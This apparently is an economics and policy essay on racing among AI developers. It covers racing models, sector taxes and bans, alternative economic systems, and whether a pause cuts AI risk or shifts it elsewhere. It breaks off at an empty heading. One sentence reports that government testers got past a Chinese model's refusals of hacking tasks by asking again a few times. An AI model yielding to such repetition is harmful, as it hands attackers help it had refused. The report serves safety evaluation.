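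Even then, transparency doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which firms cannot restart once they have stopped. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But at moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can at first make the outcome worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. A rule requiring both firms to stop on the same day would mean that neither had to go first.

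*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han used to study how people behave in such races. Players get ahead faster by choosing Unsafe, but may lose everything even if they win. Those who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of that loss, depending on the version. The planned comparison of the 60% and 90% versions found no clear difference in behaviour. Further analysis linked Unsafe choices to the rival's last move, the player's own first move and whether the player was ahead or behind. The players were not running companies, and each risked only their own winnings, but the result gives little support to the idea that greater danger alone will slow a race.

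### How much a common rule could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule. In the model, three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each wants the commercial prize for leading, and each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

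| What the companies do | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| All three obey a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in this table maximises the companies' combined payoff, without counting anyone else's losses. Even on selfish grounds, the companies would be far better off if something forced them all to slow down. The rule cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, which is close to a pause, though research continues because total computing power keeps doubling every six months.

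If only one company slowed this much, it would achieve only about a quarter of the benefit, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57%. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed would also help little. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the probability would fall only to about 54%, because the others' caution would make racing less dangerous and each company would race harder. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it sets up safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

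These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals and the benefits that customers would lose by waiting. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the probability to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

Gan also separates the two problems this section began with. Starting from 75%, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, and the companies' disregard for one another's losses accounts for the rest. Starting from 25%, the contest's share is 44%. A policy that dealt with only one of the two problems would leave a good part of the extra risk.

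### Taxes and bans for particular uses

Firms can also adopt AI too fast, even if nobody is racing to invent it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and the more capable it is, the more harm it would do. Society learns about the danger over time, since each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

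A planner who cared about everyone would let a sector switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeded the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful one. The least dangerous sectors would switch first. In one example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and half of the sectors that use it could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60. Adoption should be slower for the better technology because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with a long and very prosperous future.

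A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only its own share of the damage, so it switches too early. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

A tax on each sector can correct this completely if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. Take a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times its output every year, and suppose the firm would bear half of that. The tax depends on four steps:

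1. The chance of a disaster that traps the sector is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5% a year. The 5% is the yearly chance of a disaster if the technology is harmful.
2. The damage that the firm ignores is twice the sector's output each year.
3. Future damage counts for less, at a discount rate of 4% a year, but grows by 2.6% a year with the technology. Its total present value is 2 ÷ 0.014, or about 143 times the sector's output.
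4. The tax is 0.5% of that, or about 71% of the sector's output.

If the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the same calculation gives a tax of five times the sector's output. No firm could pay that, so the tax would in effect be a ban.

A single tax rate for the whole economy works only if the sectors that are most dangerous for society are also the most dangerous for the firms in them. Otherwise, the tax delays the wrong sectors. In that case, temporarily banning the most dangerous uses and leaving the rest unrestricted can do better than the tax. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation.

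This is good theoretical support for governing AI sector by sector, but it supports limits on uses of AI more directly than a pause on training. It also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn to use AI safely mainly by using it, a long ban would delay the knowledge needed to lift the ban.

### How much risk is worth taking

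Even if a rule stops firms from taking too much risk, society still has to decide how much risk to accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run a technology that raises living standards by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He concludes that it should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. In the United States that value is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year.

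The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth. If they value every doubling of consumption equally, the society should stop only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer (a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the society should not start in either case.

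Jones then considers a single gamble, which either kills everyone at once or brings lasting 10% growth. With risk aversion of 2, the gamble is worth taking only if the risk of extinction is below 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%. Longer life is a much stronger argument against a lasting ban than economic growth is, because if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would rise to 29%.

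The argument is weaker against a temporary pause, because the medical benefits would still arrive, though too late for some people. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. His calculation is for a society that counts everyone's life, and a company in a race has no reason to stop at the same point. Even people who accept his most generous limits therefore need a rule to enforce them.

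### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the rule covers every relevant competitor, but a rival not bound by it could keep choosing Fast while the others bear the expense of being Careful.

They also assume that a neutral government writes the rule. In the two-firm example, both firms gain from a fine that binds them both, which may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. But a firm that won an exemption while its rival obeyed would earn 16 instead of 10, so even a firm that sincerely wants a common rule would be willing to spend up to 6 lobbying for its own exemption.

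Finally, nobody knows how to put a monetary value on some of the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax requires an estimate of the damage in every sector, and Jones calls his own yearly risks "completely made up". This is a serious problem for taxes but a smaller one for fines and bans. To make Careful the more profitable choice in the two-firm example, the government needs to know how much a firm gains by choosing Fast (6), not how much damage a catastrophe would do. It still has to judge that the harm is bad enough to forbid, but it can do that without putting a monetary value on democracy or human survival.

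## Would a different economic system build AI more safely?

Some critics of a pause want to remove the profit motive instead. Their argument works only if profit is the main reason anyone builds dangerous AI. If governments would build it anyway, much of the danger would remain under a new economic system, and the critics would have less reason to prefer that change to a pause.

### The economic alignment problem

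In AI research, "alignment" is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is economic as well as technical. They write from the perspective of post-growth economics, a school that wants rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits rather than economic growth. In their view, an economy built around endless growth does not reliably serve people or the environment, so the AI it produces is unlikely to serve them either.

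They describe two ways the economy could make AI dangerous. The first is that companies in an arms race have reason to put speed before safety, which the models of racing firms support. Second, they fear that a growth economy would train AI to pursue growth as a goal, until a superintelligent system treated people as resources for its own expansion. This second argument is much less convincing. Developers train a model to predict text, and then to complete tasks and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. They do not train it to raise national output. The need for revenue affects which tasks a company chooses and how soon it releases the model, but a non-profit laboratory using the same methods would still not know how to guarantee the model's goals.

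Besides their proposals on ownership, they would cap the energy that data centres use, or give developers a "compute budget", because greater efficiency often leads people to use more of a resource (the rebound effect). If chips became twice as efficient and customers responded by running three times as many queries, energy use would rise by half unless it were capped.

A cap would be a weaker limit on what AI can do. Between 2022 and 2024, the smallest model that could reach a set score on a general-knowledge test halved in size about every 3.3 months, according to data that O'Neill and colleagues collected. At that rate, the smallest model with that score would be about 150 times smaller after two years. The trend rests on only five models, but it suggests that a government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities still.

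O'Neill and colleagues also want to prioritise "tool AI", specialised systems that people use for particular problems, over agents that make decisions on people's behalf. They would govern AI as a commons, a shared resource under democratic control at several levels, from local to international. The main AI laboratories could become collectively owned non-profits, or governments could nationalise AI development or set up an international institution like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund together.

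A government could adopt many of these measures without changing the wider economy. A compute budget, an environmental tax and a restriction on autonomous agents all regulate one industry, and a strict enough compute budget would be the kind of curtailment that people who make the futility argument dismiss.

No measurements support the paper's larger claim that the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) "would likely be much lower" in a post-growth economy. O'Neill and colleagues give five reasons for the claim. One is that such an economy would already serve human wellbeing, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another is that the race between profit-seeking companies would ease, which is plausible but does not address races between governments. Their new data cover how fast AI is progressing and how exposed 417 occupations are to automation. They could not have compared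 AI risk in growth and post-growth economies, because no country has a post-growth economy.

### Competition without greedy owners

An earlier paper, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), describes in more detail how the economy could come to harm people. Pueyo assumes that engineers have solved the technical alignment problem, so that AI perfectly serves the companies that use it, and that governments mainly create markets and otherwise leave them alone.

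In this thought experiment, nobody has to choose growth as a goal. Companies that grow faster displace those that grow more slowly, much as natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring. Growth depends on retained earnings, the money a company keeps:

Retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − depreciation − taxes

Pueyo asks what would happen to wages, taxes and payments to shareholders if superintelligent systems ran companies. Wages would fall to what people need to survive and keep working, or to nothing if machines were cheaper. Governments would have to negotiate taxes with companies far more capable than they were. Shareholders would lose out too, because companies that paid them would grow more slowly than companies that reinvested everything. If two companies of equal size each earned 10% a year on their capital, and one paid half of that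 to its owners while the other reinvested it all, the second would be about ten times as large after 50 years. Eventually companies would sell mostly to one another, and the economy would keep growing without serving any human purpose.

This reasoning counts against one of O'Neill and colleagues' proposals, which is to turn AI companies into non-profits. A non-profit pays nothing to owners, so in Pueyo's model it would be among the winners of the competition for growth. The proposal would therefore change little if the companies still had to outgrow one another to survive.

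The model fits the AI industry of 2026 less well. Its leading companies use outside money as well as their own earnings to grow. They could not raise tens of billions of dollars without promising investors a return, so competition for funds currently favours companies that offer one. Pueyo's outcome would become likely only once companies no longer needed human investors, so it is a warning about a later stage of AI development.

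Pueyo doubts that minimum rules could prevent this, because global markets make it hard for governments to take power back, and competition would tend to push out any human who lived off the companies without contributing to them. Pueyo also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that nuclear regulation deals with objects and materials, whereas nobody knew how to write rules for such a variety of software. That objection is weaker now that frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that governments can count.

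Pueyo would instead change what makes a company succeed. Each company would publish a "common good balance sheet" of its social and environmental performance, ideally checked by independent auditors, and customers and public bodies would favour companies that did well. The sheet could include a measure of how dangerous the company's software was. Companies and markets would remain, at least at first, so the proposal resembles regulation that rewards safety in many ways.

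### Dangerous technology in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the obvious test of whether dangerous technology is safer without private shareholders. Its plutonium industry allows an unusually close comparison with its American counterpart. The United States made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, and the Soviet Union made it at Mayak, in the southern Urals.

In *Plutopia*, a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, the historian Kate Brown estimates that Hanford and Mayak each released about 350 million curies of radioactivity over four decades, compared with 50 to 100 million from the Chernobyl accident. Physics World cites a lower figure from Brown's book, at least 200 million curies from each plant. The totals are uncertain, but both sources put the two plants roughly level. Most of the pollution came from normal operation. At its peak, Hanford put 19,000 curies a day into the Columbia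 River. When Mayak ran short of storage tanks, it poured 3.2 million curies of high-level waste into the Techa River over three years without anyone warning the people who drank from it.

Hanford hardly operated in a free market. The federal government paid for it, and DuPont and General Electric ran it without having to win customers. Both plants were part of a military race. Brown explains in Northwest News Network's *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013) that the Soviets had a good idea of what was happening at Hanford, and thought that if the Americans were cutting corners on waste, they had to do the same to keep up.

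Biological weapons are an even clearer case of danger without a profit motive, since no company could sell them on an open market. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, according to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, once the region's Communist Party chief, admitted the truth in 1992.

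The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had found the official story plausible, but changed his mind after leading a team to the city. The resulting study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. The Soviet government had moved production years earlier to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a strain three times as lethal.

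The Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest that any nation has undertaken, according to a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet government greatly expanded the programme as it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Soviet officials believed that the United States had a secret programme too, and American disinformation in the late 1960s may have encouraged them. In fact, President Nixon had decided in November 1969 to end the American offensive programme (Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016). Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish what the Soviet weapons were for, so rivalry is a likely but unproven motive.

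Chernobyl is in one way a better test than either weapons programme, because it produced electricity for civilians. A state ministry ran the plant and no shareholder stood to gain from skimping on safety, yet one of its reactors exploded in 1986.

These cases show that under public ownership, the owner of a hazard may also control the investigation of it, whereas a private AI company at least has a regulator that doesn't own it. The Soviet government could hide the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths because it ran the facility and barred foreigners from the city. The United States had a similar problem. Brown describes how, in the 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission responded to the first study of cancers along the Columbia River by attacking the scientist and commissioning a rival study.

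Post-growth economists can fairly reply that they do not want to revive the Soviet Union. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* describes the historian Aaron Benanav's view that capitalism and Soviet socialism shared the fault of judging everything by a single measure, which was profit under capitalism and total output under Soviet planning. On this view, Sverdlovsk and Mayak show what happens when a state pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. They show that abolishing private profit is not enough to make technology safe, but they do not test the post-growth claim.

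They also don't show that profit makes no difference. A company can gain enormously by replacing its workers with AI, and it can leave most of the damage from a catastrophe to others. A government would have to deal with that damage, and it also has to consider unemployment, stability and its own popularity. Officials who gained nothing personally from buying chips would also have less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. So profit quite likely makes AI development faster than it would be under state planning. But if the advantage of another system is slower AI development, a rule that slows development could provide some of the same benefit.

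### State and market in Chinese AI

China, the most important present-day case, mixes the two systems. In 2017 the state set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It puts public money into chipmaking and AI, and requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer chatbots to the public. Yet China's best-known models come mostly from companies that compete for customers, staff and investment. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

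The Chinese state therefore has more influence over its AI industry's direction than the US government usually has over its own, though companies make most of the decisions about which models to build and how to sell them. The state and investors usually push companies in the same direction, so outsiders cannot easily tell how a Chinese company would behave without state encouragement, and China is weak evidence about whether profit or national ambition matters more. It does show that a government with great power over its companies can still choose to have them race.

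### Profit, rivalry and the wish for benefits

At least three motives drive AI development. Companies want profit, governments want an advantage over other governments, and many people simply want what AI might provide, such as new medicines. Each proposed change would affect these motives differently:

| Change | Profit | Rivalry between states | Wish for benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies become non-profits but still compete | Payments to owners end, but pressure to grow remains | Remains | Remains |
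| One country nationalises its AI companies | Ends in that country's AI industry | Remains, and could increase | Remains |
| One country adopts a post-growth economy | Falls in that country | Remains | Falls somewhat |
| Major countries share one laboratory and ban all others | Ends at the frontier | Falls sharply if inspectors can detect cheating | Remains |
| The whole world adopts a post-growth economy | Falls everywhere | Military rivalry could remain | Falls somewhat |

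Rivalry between states is the hardest motive to remove by changing ownership. Schmachtenberger blames rivalry of every kind, and his theory fits the Soviet record better than one based on private ownership alone. Agreements between governments address state rivalry more directly, which is one purpose of the talks between the United States and China.

People in a post-growth economy would still want the benefits of AI. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI could help a society allocate resources according to people's needs instead of prices. A society that hoped for this would have a reason to build AGI, though perhaps less reason to hurry.

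To support public ownership, they quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who compares private development of superintelligence to building atomic bombs by "letting Uber just improvise". The comparison is a good argument against leaving the work to a start-up, but it is weak support for government projects, because the US government ran the atomic bomb project and its plutonium production contaminated the Hanford site with radioactive waste.

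An international laboratory would avoid some of that danger, because its members would not be racing one another. They would also represent many of the people a disaster would harm, so they would have reason to take more of the damage into account than a company does. But the laboratory would have to replace the other frontier developers, or it would be just one more competitor. CERN never faced this problem, because particle physics offers little immediate profit or military advantage and its members had little reason to build secret rivals. A single laboratory would also concentrate an extraordinary amount of power, and whoever controlled it might be very hard to remove.

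Public AI already exists on a smaller scale. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the country's national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus. They published the model with its training data and methods, which commercial developers rarely do, and they respected website owners' requests that AI developers not use their text.

Apertus shows that a public institution can build a useful model and be unusually open about it. It is much weaker evidence about safety at the frontier, because it was less capable than the best commercial models and its makers were not trying to win a race. Openness can also increase some risks, because a developer cannot take back the copies of a model that people have downloaded. This would matter far more for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

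### Whether new owners would build a different technology

Public ownership might also leave the technology itself largely unchanged. In *Socialism After AI*, the writer Evgeny Morozov complains that socialists treat technology as a neutral tool that better institutions can simply redirect. He argues that a chatbot already embodies commercial choices. Companies trained it on cheaply collected text, gave it a conversational manner that encourages attachment, and charged for access. A government that nationalised the company would inherit those choices.

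Morozov's deeper objection is that AI changes the people who are supposed to govern it. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, but millions of people have formed their ideas of writing, teaching and friendship while using them. Voters therefore cannot settle their values first and then apply them to AI. He wants cities, cooperatives and social movements to run many experiments with AI and abandon those that go badly.

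Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that he does not think technologies are "mere tools" either, but his main concern is who decides which ones get funded. He proposes elected investment boards on which workers, consumers, experts and the wider society would choose among companies' proposals, though small experiments would not need permission. In one example, the education sector has 100 million points to invest in a year, and a new AI system for a school district would need 20 to 30 million of them. Funding it would mean giving up something else, and he wants that choice to be public.

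Frontier AI is a harder case for Morozov's approach than for Benanav's. An experiment with a local school's chatbot can fail harmlessly, but a society might be unable to abandon a failed experiment with superintelligence. An investment board could refuse to fund the largest training runs, which would in effect be a pause. But the pause would bind only the board's own country, and the board might approve the runs anyway if its members feared a foreign rival.

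Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, answers that Benanav's firms and his idea of efficiency are themselves products of capitalism. He also objects, more practically, that Benanav designs the new institutions in detail but barely explains how anyone would win the power to create them. The "policy roadmap" from O'Neill and colleagues has a similar gap. It matches problems with policies, but it has no dates and doesn't explain how its supporters would overcome the companies' opposition.

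### The time available

Even determined governments have needed years to replace an economic system. The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 and launched their first five-year plan in 1928. China's Communists took power in 1949 and had brought most private industry under state control by 1956. Both governments already held power, used a great deal of coercion, and changed only their own country. Russia later moved quickly in the other direction, selling off much of its industry within a few years, but only after the Soviet state collapsed in 1991.

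AI is advancing much faster than that. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that continued for the seven years that China's Communists needed, the tasks would become about 4,000 times longer. Extrapolating so far is risky, and O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend might not hold for real-world work. They also report that in 2020, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2062, and that in April 2026, they expected it in 2032.

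Pueyo calls for economic changes but argues that they would work only before a "point of no return", which could come well before superintelligence as companies gain more power over what people want and societies come to depend on automated decisions. A democratic transition that began today and took 20 years would finish in 2046, fourteen years after the date in the Metaculus forecast.

Some changes in ownership can happen much sooner. During the 2008 financial crisis, the British government took control of large banks within months, and it could do the same to an AI company in an emergency. But taking over a few companies would not change the wider economy, so critics who are waiting for that change still have a reason to support a pause.

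## Does a pause reduce risk, or only delay and move it?

During a pause, companies would still want to build more capable AI. That pressure could build until the pause ended, move to developers or methods the pause didn't cover, or fade as investors and engineers found other things to do.

### What two years could buy

Suppose frontier AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each extra year of safety work before the dangerous models arrive cuts the remaining chance by a quarter. A one-year delay lowers the risk to 15%, and a two-year delay to 11.25%. These figures assume that everyone obeys the pause and that nobody makes up the lost time later.

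Nobody has measured the 20% starting risk, but the case for delay depends little on it, because cutting any starting risk by a quarter is worth something. The case depends much more on how much the risk falls with each year of delay.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk", because today's models show researchers both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He gives no figure, and the delay he recommends would also affect the company he runs. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. If he is right, a pause of the same length would reduce risk far more now than it would have then.

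Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This strengthens the case for taking more time, but also makes it less certain that two years would achieve much. If each year of work cut the remaining risk by only 10%, two years would lower a 20% risk to 16.2%.

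### Pressure that builds up

A pause on large training runs would not stop companies from buying chips or looking for better methods. Suppose that each year their computing power doubles and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result. After a two-year pause, they could train a model with the equivalent of 16 times the computing power of the largest run before the pause. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in stages and seen how each intermediate model behaved.

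If the companies needed only six months after the pause to reach that level, the real delay would be six months instead of two years, and the risk in the example would be 17.3%. The sudden jump could raise the risk further, because safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study.

A pause can delay a risk without reducing it, as happened with nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but weapons designers kept working. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion people have ever set off.

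After a pause, AI companies would probably not fully catch up to where they would have been without it. They learn which methods work at scale by training large models, and the pause would forbid that, so their methods would improve more slowly. A government could also limit the catch-up by restricting chip purchases or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, instead of letting the pause simply expire on a fixed date.

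### Work that moves elsewhere

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to places, firms or methods that the restriction does not cover. Economists have measured it most carefully in climate policy, where the leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the regulated area divided by the fall inside it. At a rate of 100%, the policy would not reduce total emissions.

Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined the results of 25 studies, mostly forecasts from economic models. Leakage rates were typically between 5% and 25%, and averaged 14%. Charging importers for the carbon in their goods reduced the average to 6%.

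Studies of how carbon policies worked in practice have found mixed results. Naegele and Zaklan examined trade flows in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (2019) and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had driven manufacturing abroad. But Aichele and Felbermayr found in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015) that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%. European governments gave many free permits to industries at risk of moving abroad, so a stricter policy might have driven more production out.

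Finance is a more worrying comparison. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart argues that effective regulation lowers the returns of the firms it covers, so money flows to substitutes it does not cover. In the 1970s, American rules capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. When market rates rose well above the cap, savers moved their money to money market funds, which were exempt. The funds grew from a few billion dollars in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982.

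The chips that train frontier AI models are about as hard to move unnoticed as a steelworks. But customers can switch to a foreign model over the internet as easily as savers switched to money market funds, and their spending would fund its developer's growth.

AI companies could also stay where they were and change their methods. If a law limited the size of a training run, they could train smaller models on better data, use more computing power for each answer from existing models, or have many models work together. Some of this work would be as dangerous as the training that the law prevented. A law that covered dangerous abilities as well as computing power would leave fewer gaps, but officials would have to test for those abilities.

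Moving an activity can also do little or no harm. In 1963 the three nuclear powers that had observed the earlier moratorium signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They moved their tests underground, where the two superpowers carried out more than a thousand. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, but it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. Its success depended on how dangerous underground testing was, and the success of an AI pause would likewise depend on how dangerous it was to do whatever developers did instead.

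### How far behind the other developers are

If frontier work moves, it will most likely go to China and to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Many of the best models are both Chinese and open-weight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

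Most other measurements find a larger gap than Kimi's:

- **Cyberattacks.** In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found about the same for a newer model, GLM-5.3.
- **General ability of open-weight models.** The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.
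- **General ability of Chinese models.** From 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14.
- **One leading Chinese model.** CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it eight months behind. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied about two months.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six months on public ones, whose questions developers can see. The American lead may be larger than any of these figures, since they cover only released models.

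If only American companies paused for two years and everyone else continued at the same pace, foreign developers would overcome even an eight-month American lead and be ahead for most of the pause. But foreign developers might slow down, because they are short of chips and have been learning from the American models.

### Whether followers need a leader

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes the practice in China, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, each of which they needed to pay for only once. They translated the answers and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

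Distillation is legal and common outside China too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models for building competitors. When American and Chinese officials discussed it in Chengdu in July, the Americans warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but promised nothing concrete. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

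A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If Washington is right that China's progress depends on distillation, an American pause would slow China too, because its developers would have no stronger models to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. So an official who blames distillation for China's progress has less reason to fear that China would race ahead during an American pause. If the two people who know the Chinese companies are right, leakage would be a bigger problem.

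Chips are the other constraint, because distillation still takes computing power and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. In November, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. If the restrictions work, China could take over less of the paused work, although the restrictions also give its developers more reason to distil.

### When moving the work makes things worse

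In the earlier example, a two-year pause lowers the risk from 20% to 11.25%. If half of the frontier work moves to developers whose risk is still 20%, the average risk is about 15.6%, so the pause loses half of its benefit. If those developers are more careless and their risk is 30%, the average is about 20.6%, which is higher than it would be without a pause.

| Share of the work that moves | Risk elsewhere 20% | Risk elsewhere 30% | Risk elsewhere 40% |
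|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| 25% | 13.4% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 15.6% | 20.6% | 25.6% |

The pause backfires in only two of these nine cases, and both require half the work to move. If AI work moved elsewhere at the average leakage rate in the climate studies, 14%, and the risk there was 30%, the average risk would be 13.9%.

There is no good estimate of the share that would move. It would probably be less than half at first, because chips are scarce. It could grow quickly during a long pause, because the gaps between models are small, particularly if customers and engineers moved too.

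The best evidence that risk would be higher elsewhere concerns misuse. AISI points out that once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or ban users, and they can remove the model's remaining safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

None of this shows whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of an AI system. They might be, if they are hurrying to overtake the American companies. But they would also reach dangerous capabilities later than those companies would have, and could use safety research published in the meantime. If they reached those capabilities six months later and learned as much as everyone else, their risk in the example would be 17.3%, not 20%.

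The averages also assume that only one group reaches dangerous AI first, and that each group's chance of being first equals its share of the work. If each group could cause a catastrophe independently, risks of 11.25% and 20% would combine to 29%. A pause that split one race into two separate ones could therefore increase the risk even if foreign developers were no more careless than American developers had been.

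### Agreements that would limit leakage

An agreement with other countries could reduce both the share of AI work that moves abroad and the risk it poses there. The ozone treaty discouraged production from moving to countries outside the treaty by restricting trade with them. Amodei's plan for pacing AI puts agreement with authoritarian governments third, after evaluators working inside each company and coordination among democratic countries, although he says the order is not strict.

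The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they are far from a pause. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

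British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

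These measures would not limit how capable AI may become, so the compact would not be a pause. It would help a pause mainly by making development safer in the places where the work might move. In the example, if half the work moved, lowering the risk there from 30% to 20% would make the pause reduce overall risk instead of increasing it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Waiting avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but if every country waited, there would be no rules until they all agreed.

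### Pressure that fades

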